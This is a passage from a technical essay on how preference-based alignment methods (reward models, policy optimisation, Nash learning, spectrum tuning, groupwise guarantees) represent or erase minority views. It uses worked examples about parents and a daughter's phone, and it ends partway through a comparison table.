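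They also worry that a set may include an extreme reward model, and prove that outliers can be removed with a limited loss of calibration. An outlier is a reward model that disagrees with the population much more often than the least contentious possible model. In the original group, the privacy model disagrees with a randomly chosen parent 30% of the time and the checking model 70%. At the strictest setting the theorem covers, the threshold is about twice the lowest achievable rate when calibration is perfect. The checking model would then be an outlier, and removing it would leave thirty parents unrepresented. The choice of threshold therefore affects which minorities stay represented.

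### Candidate responses that are too alike

None of these methods can learn from a disagreement that annotators had no way to express. An annotator usually chooses among two to four responses generated by language models. If all of them advise against checking the daughter's phone, the thirty parents who want to check it can't choose a response they agree with.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) measured how common such disagreement is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday requests. Three responses were written to cover a dimension of human values, with one at each end and one in the middle, and the fourth was a standard chatbot answer. The main dimensions were secular versus traditional values, and self-expression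 versus survival, meaning individual autonomy versus economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both.

In English, the responses of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and their positions covered those of only 41% of participants. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the four included a traditional one in 15% of cases and one that stressed survival in 30%. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, did not reliably produce more varied values.

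Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response makes similar ones less likely. They asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether the change improved training, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated conversations that often concerned values. A language model played the annotator and always chose the response closer to one given value, such as tradition. When the responses were sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, fine-tuning methods including direct preference optimisation barely moved the model towards that value, and the trained model beat the original about half the time. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, it won roughly 70–90% of the time. The same language model labelled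 the data and decided the winners, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses but provides little evidence about real annotators.

The simulated annotator never disagreed with anyone, so this failure occurred with an individual target. It counts against premise 3 because the same techniques worked or failed depending on whether the candidate responses differed on the value in question. The problem is worse for a group because its members differ on several values at once, and the candidates have to differ on all of those values.

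Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the new sampling method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, which they compare with PRISM:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

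Its annotators come from the same five countries as the survey and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. When ten or more people judge the same prompt, researchers can measure how a group splits, and the explanations could help separate ambiguity from differences in values. The weakness is that researchers still rely on a language model to determine what counts as a diverse set of responses. Even with the new method, almost half of the sets in the earlier test contained no response that stressed survival.

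### Thin data, stereotypes and jury selection

Sixty-seven comparisons are too few to learn a person's views on everything a chatbot might be asked, so a model has to fill the gaps with the views of people who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that relying too much on other people's views can erase unusual ones. Developers can also fill the gaps with a language model's guesses at what each person would choose, but these guesses are more accurate for some people than for others.

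Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend a limited budget of human labels in that situation. Their method estimates how far the guess for person $i$ on question $j$ is likely to be wrong, $s_{ij}$, and how accurately the data represent that person so far, $U_i$. It then asks the question with the largest gain, which is roughly proportional to

$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

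where $w_i$ is a weight that the developer assigns to the person and $\varepsilon$ is now a small constant. The lower $\rho$ is, the more the method favours people whom the data represent badly. With their settings of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a question to someone at $U = 0.6$ counts about four times as much as an equally informative question to someone at 0.9.

With real labels for 20% of the comparisons, training recovered 75–86% of the average gain in predictive quality from using real labels for all of them. But the experiment used written profiles with synthetic preferences instead of people, so it is better evidence for the allocation rule than for 20% being enough in a human population.

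Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual data. When Gordon and colleagues removed individual annotators from their network and left only the groups, the average error was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full version and 0.90 for the standard classifier. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement over the standard classifier. A developer who fills a jury seat with "a conservative woman" and treats the prediction as what conservative women think commits the ecological fallacy, inferring an individual's views from a group's average. Jury learning reduces this risk by sampling real annotators and showing where each stands within their group.

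Wu and Bodhwani note that narrower groups leave fewer respondents behind each estimate. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the jury-learning test were conservative Hispanic men, so any jury with several seats for them would repeatedly draw on the same few people. Collecting the details needed to define these groups also puts annotators' privacy at risk, since an attacker might recover facts such as their sexual orientation from the system.

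Whoever picks the jury can still exclude a group, deliberately or through ignorance. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a company might use a jury to evade blame for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and opening the interface to the public, so people can try other juries and object to the one in use. The thirty parents could then see how many seats they have and whether one more would have changed the advice, but the company would still decide whether to add the seat.

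## What optimisation does to minority views

Policy optimisation can erase a split in a group's preferences even when the reward model captures it exactly. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model's scores imply the same percentage. The finished model may still give answer A 98 times out of 100.

### Where the exponential comes from

The exact solution of the standard training objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its score, has a short proof. For a fixed prompt, the objective is

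$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Let $s = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation, and define the candidate solution as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,s\,r(y)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z\big]$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

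$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For two answers, $Z$ drops out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{\,s\,(r(A)-r(B))}$$

### From 60/40 to 98/2

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, so the exponential in the last formula is $1.5^s$. The table shows how often the trained model gives each answer, first for a reference policy that gave both equally often and then for one that gave A 20% of the time.

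| Strength $s$ | A/B from a 50/50 start | A/B from a 20/80 start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 50/50 | 20/80 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 27/73 |
| 2 | 69/31 | 36/64 |
| 5 | 88/12 | 65/35 |
| 10 | 98/2 | 94/6 |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, strength 1 reproduces the annotators' split and strength 10 nearly eliminates answer B. The more lopsided the split, the faster the minority answer disappears as strength increases. If the hundred parents could choose only between leaving the phone alone and checking it, a model trained on their 70–30 split at strength 10 would advise checking it in about one of every 4,800 replies.

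Sharpening is desirable if the 40% are mistaken. Asked whether a whale is a fish, a model that answers no 98% of the time is better than one that answers no 60% of the time. Sharpening also suits an individual target. If Ana picks A only 60% of the time because she finds the question hard, she benefits from getting A more often.

In a group, a 60/40 split can mean that 40 people in 100 reliably want B. Whether sharpening is a failure then depends on the group target. If everyone cares equally, a model that always answers A gives 60% of people the answer they want, while a model that answers A 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answers A 98% of the time therefore gives no cause for complaint to a developer who wants the highest average satisfaction, but it does to one who wants to match the population's distribution.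 If the model starts out giving both answers equally often, every increase in optimisation strength beyond 1 makes that match worse. Premise 3 is false here because the same comparisons and training serve one target well and another badly.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. If the objective has no penalty for diverging from the reference policy, a 51–49 split in preferences is enough to cause it, because always giving the top-scoring response gives the highest expected reward.

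The penalty prevents total collapse, but it brings in the reference policy's leanings, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A developer could get 60/40 from a 20/80 start by setting the strength to about 4.4, but one strength normally applies to all questions, and that setting would be wrong for any question where the reference policy leaned differently. Xiao and colleagues prove that this bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with related measures does not remove it. Stopping training early helps only partly, since the optimum that training approaches is biased.

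Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(y')}}$$

This is the earlier solution with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives every response equal probability, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40 whatever the model did before. But most strings of words are gibberish, so the practical version applies the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard training, Xiao and colleagues' method reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

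This measure compares the language model with the reward model, which may misrepresent the group. For the hundred parents' three responses, the Bradley–Terry scores were about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. A language model that matched these scores perfectly would advise leaving the phone alone in 53% of replies, going through it together in 30% and checking it in 17%. Leaving the phone alone was the first choice of 70 parents, and checking it was the first choice of the other 30. With more than two responses, removing the bias from policy optimisation is not enough to match the distribution of people's favourite answers.

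### Models before and after training

Pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next word the probability with which people write it, so it does not tend to concentrate probability on the most common views. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) therefore expected pretrained models to reflect the opinions of internet users better than models that had gone through further training.

They tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries, and on 120 personality questions answered by people around the world. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and people's distributions of answers, which is 0 when the two are identical, so lower is better. The table gives the distance before and after the further training.

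| Model | US opinions | Japanese opinions | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained as Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, trained as Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

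The distance grew in every case except GPT-3 on personality. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were the same model before and after training. The pretrained models were not good matches either. Each was further from both the American and the Japanese answers than those answers were from each other, which was a distance of 0.26.

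The "after" models had been through all of their developers' post-training, including instruction tuning, so these results don't isolate the effect of policy optimisation. They are consistent with the formula, but imitating a narrow set of example answers could also reduce variety.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied free text instead of multiple-choice answers. They asked the pretrained Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short, controversial questions and sampled five replies to each. GPT-4 labelled every reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The pretrained model usually took one side in each reply, but the side often changed between replies. The chat model's replies were much more consistent and about eleven times as long, and most presented both sides. On a separate set of open-ended questions, the material the chat model left out came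 mainly from pretrained replies that GPT-4 rated unhelpful.

Lake and colleagues conclude that training reduces distributional pluralism but increases Overton pluralism. Both effects are compatible with sharpening. On a survey question the model has to pick one option, so concentrating on the likeliest one loses the others. In free text, a single reply can contain both sides, and if most annotators prefer balanced replies, optimisation will concentrate on those. People's preference for assertive answers may have the opposite effect, as Sorensen and colleagues point out. The finding that little useful material was lost also depends on GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, and GPT-4 had itself gone through this kind of training, so it could rate a bluntly stated minority view as unhelpful.

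These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the pattern persisted in newer ones. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of them distributions of human answers. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on questions about random draws from an urn, which involve no opinions.

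Instruction tuning also made the models worse at adopting a particular person's views. Each model saw some of one person's answers and had to predict the next. Across these tasks and others where the examples should change the model's expectations, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Often the larger problem was overconfidence. On the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, the pretrained Gemma 3 predicted people's answers correctly 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%, but the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. A model that predicts every person's next answer with near certainty is a poor basis for both steerable and distributional pluralism.

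### Training on the distribution itself

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment method designed to make a model's answers match a population's, and suggested training on survey data. The mathematical reason to expect this to work is that the usual loss for predicting text rewards accurate percentages. If a share $p(y)$ of people give answer $y$ and the model gives it with probability $q(y)$, the expected loss is

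$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \text{constant} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. For a 60/40 population, a model that answers 60/40 has a loss of 0.67 and one that answers 98/2 has a loss of 1.58. Expected reward behaves differently. It is a weighted average of the scores, so shifting more probability to the top-scoring answer always raises it.

Spectrum tuning applies this loss to more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, chat preferences and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes the task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. For the first output, the best it can do is spread its probability according to the description. As it sees more outputs, it has to adjust its predictions to the person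 or process that produced them.

The researchers tested the models on datasets from sources not used in training. The GlobalOpinionQA results below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a measure related to the distances above but on a different scale. Lower is again better.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
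| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across all 21 comparisons, spectrum tuning came closer to the target than the pretrained model in 10, equalled it in 10 and did worse in one. Its gain over instruction tuning was much larger than its gain over pretraining, so the method mostly preserves what pretraining provides. It also makes that usable, because spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers to a question, compared with about half for the pretrained models.

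When the researchers used the same training procedure on tasks with one correct answer, the average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the varied data and 0.083 for the pretrained models. The choice of data therefore mattered, and the loss function alone was not enough to preserve the distribution. When they applied spectrum tuning to instruction-tuned models, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from pretrained models. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to destroy the information about how people differ, at least in models of this size.

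Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as pretrained ones on standard tests of ability but generally worse than instruction-tuned ones, and they often ignored precise requests such as a limit of five words. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and giving the right spread of replies may conflict so much that developers will need separate models. Many companies restrict access to their pretrained models, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat these comparisons on the assistants that most people use.

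Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the percentages, using about 70% of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The results were measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability would have to move between the answer options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained one on new questions.

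Changing the sampling temperature gave some of this improvement without training on opinions. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales, so for a single-word answer a higher temperature has the opposite effect to stronger optimisation. At $\tau = 10$, the 98/2 model in the earlier example would return to 60/40. Choosing the best single temperature for all the survey questions reduced Jo's distance from 0.22 to 0.17, a little over half of the gain from training. Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so it can't help when the model ranks them wrongly.

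Matching distributions in free text was much harder. Jo also used *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how a panel of 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". After training, matching the panel on new questions would still have required moving an average of 67% of the model's probability, compared with about 74% before. For a fifth of the questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any of the panel's.

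Training on survey questions about one topic, such as politics or Covid-19, also brought the model closer to people's answers on nearly every other topic, with some of the largest gains on trust in institutions. The side effects were less predictable. Training on the opinion surveys lowered scores on most of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports. Training on *Family Feud* raised them, but the model then told jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its short stories. These results come from one model of a billion parameters, so they show what can happen but are weak evidence about larger systems.

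Distribution matching replaces the standard technique, and it needs data that may not exist. Surveys ask fixed questions with fixed options, and Sorensen and colleagues observe that for many open-ended requests it isn't clear that anyone knows how often people would give each response. For example, no survey records what share of parents would suggest going through a daughter's phone together.

### Dropping the reward

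A different repair keeps the comparisons and gives up the single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people $P(y \succ y')$ who prefer the first. Because no response needs a score of its own, a preference model can represent a majority cycle. To compare two policies, one draws a response from each and asks how often people prefer the first policy's:

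$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Training then looks for the policy with the best result against its most dangerous rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a policy that no rival beats on average. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each side tries to produce the response that people prefer. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself. In Nash-MD, the paper's main algorithm, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. Nash-MD's designers proved that it reaches the equilibrium when a policy is a simple table of probabilities, and they tested a version for language models on a summarisation task.

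The three parents in a majority cycle show how this differs from maximising a reward. If the model always advised leaving the phone alone, a rival that always advised checking it would win two of the three votes. Any other fixed answer loses to some rival in the same way. If the model gives each response a third of the time, a rival that always gives the same response wins 2–1 against one of the three, loses 1–2 to another and ties when the model gives the same response, so it averages half the votes. The equilibrium is therefore an even mixture.

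Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats by majority margins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces maximal lotteries, and they cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule to satisfy adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. In their experiment with Gemma 2 2B, an algorithm of the Nash learning family gave each of three colours about 33% of the time when the simulated preferences formed a cycle, whereas ordinary reward optimisation settled arbitrarily on one colour. For the five people whose majority favourite was blue, the Nash learning algorithm answered "blue" nearly always, whether or not green was among the options.

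The probabilities in a maximal lottery don't match the options' shares of first choices. Among the 23 voters whose preferences formed a cycle, 8 ranked A first, 9 ranked B first and 6 ranked C first. A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 27%, B 64% and C 9%. A reward model trained on the same voters' preferences would rank C highest.

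Nash learning does not protect a minority either when there is no cycle. In the 60/40 question, a policy that always answers A beats every policy that sometimes answers B, so the equilibrium is to always answer A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed this with a 3–2 split between two colours, where models trained with either method gave the majority's colour almost exclusively. The hundred parents would get the same advice from Nash learning as from reward modelling, because leaving the phone alone beats each alternative by 70 to 30.

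Developers can add a penalty for leaving the reference policy, as in ordinary training. Halpern and colleagues write $\tau$ for its weight. The derivation at the start of this section then applies, with each response's expected share of votes against the equilibrium policy in place of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

On the 60/40 question, A's share of votes is 0.1 higher than B's whatever the policy. A policy that starts at 50/50 ends at 73/27 with $\tau = 0.1$, and with $\tau = 0.01$ it gives B about once in 22,000 replies. As before, the outcome depends on the penalty.

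Nash learning counts as a modified technique because of how much adaptation it needs. It uses the same comparisons and still trains by reinforcement, but it changes what the model learns from the comparisons and what it optimises. It handles cycles in preferences sensibly, follows majorities where they exist and has a guarantee about average satisfaction, though the guarantee depends on what can be learned from comparisons. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

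Sorensen and colleagues note that answering at random in fixed proportions is undesirable when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. The mix of answers may be fair across thousands of conversations, but each parent who asks about the phone gets only one of them, and the next parent to type the same question may get the opposite advice.

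## What comparisons reveal about a group's welfare

Reward models and Nash learning both train on records of which response people preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. With a single person this is a small problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person compared the same responses many times, with the noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fitted scores would recover her utilities up to a constant. A developer could then identify the response she values most with certainty. For a group, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to identify the best response.

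### Same percentages, different averages

Suppose person $i$ would get a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from response $y$, and chooses between two responses with probability

$$P(i \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer, and it is the same for everybody. With $\eta = 4.6$, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

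Now take two towns of a hundred parents each. Every parent compares "leave the phone alone" with "check it tonight" once.

| | Parents | Utility of leaving it alone minus utility of checking it | Chance of choosing "leave it alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 70 | +0.30 | 80% |
| Town A | 30 | −1 | 1% |
| Town B | 100 | +0.055 | 56.3% |

"Leave it alone" wins 56.3% of the comparisons in both towns. In town B it is the better response by 0.055 on average. In town A, checking the phone is better by 0.09 on average, because thirty parents care about it a great deal. The developer can't tell from the comparisons which town they came from, however many parents take part.

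The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as the difference in utility grows. More than tripling the difference, from 0.30 to 1, only raises the chance of choosing the better response from 80% to 99%. If the chance rose in a straight line with the difference, the percentage would determine the average difference. Halpern and colleagues note that with a curve of any other shape, populations with identical percentages can differ in average utility.

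### How much average utility a method can lose

Choosing the wrong response in town A costs little, since the two averages are close. Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the mistake can get with a quantity called distortion, which they adapt from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

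A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the utility the best policy would give them. The best policy is the one a developer would choose if everyone's utilities were known. If there is a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, it applies to the best policy too. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons.

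They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The proof uses a population that hides its best response. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$ and 19 parents in a hundred give one particular response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 81 give that response 0 and every other response 0.1. Any two responses then split the parents almost exactly 50–50, and a small adjustment makes the split exact. The developer can only guess which response the 19 care about. That response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, so a wrong guess loses a factor of about 2.3.

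Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in comparisons, attains this limit exactly. The proof is short. With $\eta = 4.6$ and utilities between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is never more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 1.149\,u(y_1) - 0.49\,u(y_2)$$

This replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound, which still holds after averaging over people. The Nash policy wins at least half the comparisons against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. So 1.149 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least 0.49 times the best average, and the distortion is at most 1.149/0.49, or about 2.34.

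Standard training does worse. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, it ends up at the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, for large $\eta$, at least about $\eta$, which is twice the Nash figure. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion, attained by Nash learning | Upper bound for standard training without a penalty |
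|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more consistently, because comparisons show how strongly someone prefers a response only through how often she picks the other one. Someone who always picks the response she prefers gives the same answers whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. In the older voting theory, which assumes people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count has infinite distortion.

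Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. But it depends on giving everyone the same 0 to 1 scale and the same $\eta$, which assumes away the problem of comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. The guarantee also covers only average utility, and they call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

### When the comparisons come from a different model

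Limiting how far the model may move from the reference policy makes standard training's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a three-response example, which can be adapted to the phone question. Suppose 96 parents get a utility of 1 from going through the phone together, 0.22 from leaving it alone and 0 from checking it. The other four get 1 from checking it and 0 from the other two responses. The developer got the candidate responses from another model, which nearly always suggests going through the phone together, so nearly every comparison is between that response and one of the other two. Checking the phone wins 4.9% of its comparisons and leaving it alone wins 4.6%, so the reward model scores checking slightly higher.

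Suppose also that the reference policy splits its replies between leaving the phone alone and checking it, and suggests going through it together so rarely that training can't make that response common within the limit. Policy optimisation then moves the model towards checking the phone, which has an average utility of 0.04, although leaving it alone has 0.21, about five times as much. In examples of this kind the ratio grows exponentially with $\eta$. About 70% of parents would choose leaving the phone alone over checking it, but direct comparisons of the two are too rare here to affect the scores. Nash learning uses each pair's percentage directly, so its distortion stays at $D(\eta)$ for any reference policy and any limit.

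The results so far assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If the choice of one depends on the other, standard training's distortion has no upper bound that depends only on $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues worry about this for Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons. A model could top the ranking and still be much less useful to the average user than one below it.

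Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, give a more favourable account of standard training. They analyse a version with reward clipping, which caps the size of the scores, and still assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy produces. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in these two sources. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors.

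$B$ is a logarithm, so it grows slowly. It must be at least 2.3 if the comparison data contain some response ten times as often as the reference policy produces it, and at least 6.9 if they contain it a thousand times as often. When the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution of responses, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open.

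So the severe loss in the phone example occurs only if the reference policy almost never gives the response that dominates the comparisons. A developer can avoid it by drawing the candidates from the reference policy. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. "Up to a constant factor" still allows a meaningful difference, since a factor of two or three matters when the distortion itself is about 2.

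Some mismatch can also be useful. Deliberately varied candidates, such as those Zhang, Milli and colleagues used, make the comparison data less like the reference policy's ordinary output, but they can help researchers learn what people with minority views prefer. If the loss grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch, using them is probably worthwhile.

### A lottery for each group

All these bounds compare the trained policy with the best single policy for the whole population, under which every user gets replies drawn from the same probabilities. Companies that run assistants often have information about individual users, such as custom instructions or saved memories. In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* used such information to extend the Nash guarantee to many groups at once.

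If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. Overlap is harder, because a user who belongs to several groups still gets one reply. The developer could remove the overlap by treating every combination of memberships as its own group, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, and many would have almost no members.

The method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, avoids this. The developer lists the groups before training and can include one that contains everybody. During training, the method keeps a probability distribution over the candidate responses for each group. When a new user arrives, it combines the distributions of the user's groups, asks the user for one comparison, and uses the answer to update them. The finished policy depends only on which groups a user is in.

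Brodkey and colleagues prove that, within every listed group, no fixed lottery is preferred to the trained policy by more than a small margin. Once that margin has shrunk to zero, the straight-line bound gives each group a distortion of at most $D(\eta)$, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of group members in the training data, so a group with 1% of the users needs ten times as many total comparisons as a group with 10% for the same margin. The margin depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so adding groups requires few extra comparisons as long as they aren't tiny.

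Knowing a user's group can more than make up for what comparisons leave out. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5. If group membership shows which response a user prefers, a policy can give everyone that response and reach an average of 1.

If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on $D(\eta)$ for any group. The guarantee is much stronger for a group whose members are like-minded. For example, suppose a group's best single lottery gives its members 0.80 on average, and they would average 0.85 if each received their own favourite response. With $\eta = 4.6$ and plenty of data, the policy gives the group at least 0.73, while the general bound guarantees only 0.34.

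Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per respondent and measured the result on ratings they had held back. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which means that group got about 93% of what its best single lottery would have given it, instead of 78%. In an exploratory study of six answers to one question, with ratings written by a language model, distortion also fell in every group they evaluated. Both tests are small, but in the coffee data real people reported how much they liked each option, so the researchers could measure welfare directly.

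This counts as a modified technique on the scale of transfer, because it keeps comparisons and the Nash objective but requires a record of each user's groups in both training and use. It suits a developer who wants every listed group to do well on average. The developer still has to choose the list, and a minority inside a listed group has no separate protection. If the thirty parents who want to check the phone form a group, they get the advice they want even though their daughters have no group.

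### One comparison or two

One comparison per person is enough to recover average utility, at least approximately. But for egalitarian targets, such as the best outcome for the worst-off, it isn't even enough to establish which of two responses is better. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everybody and a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about equality should prefer the first. But comparisons between the two split 50–50, just as they would if everybody were indifferent.

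The two groups of a hundred parents both split 70–30 on every pair of responses, so a developer can't tell from the percentages which group is which. But a developer who wants to avoid everyone's worst outcome should suggest going through the phone together for the original hundred and leaving it alone for the other hundred.

Suppose each parent now says whether they prefer leaving the phone alone to going through it together, and whether they prefer going through it together to checking it.

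| Each parent's pair of answers | Original hundred | Other hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving it alone over together, together over checking it | 70 | 40 |
| Together over leaving it alone, together over checking it | 0 | 30 |
| Leaving it alone over together, checking it over together | 0 | 30 |
| Together over leaving it alone, checking it over together | 30 | 0 |

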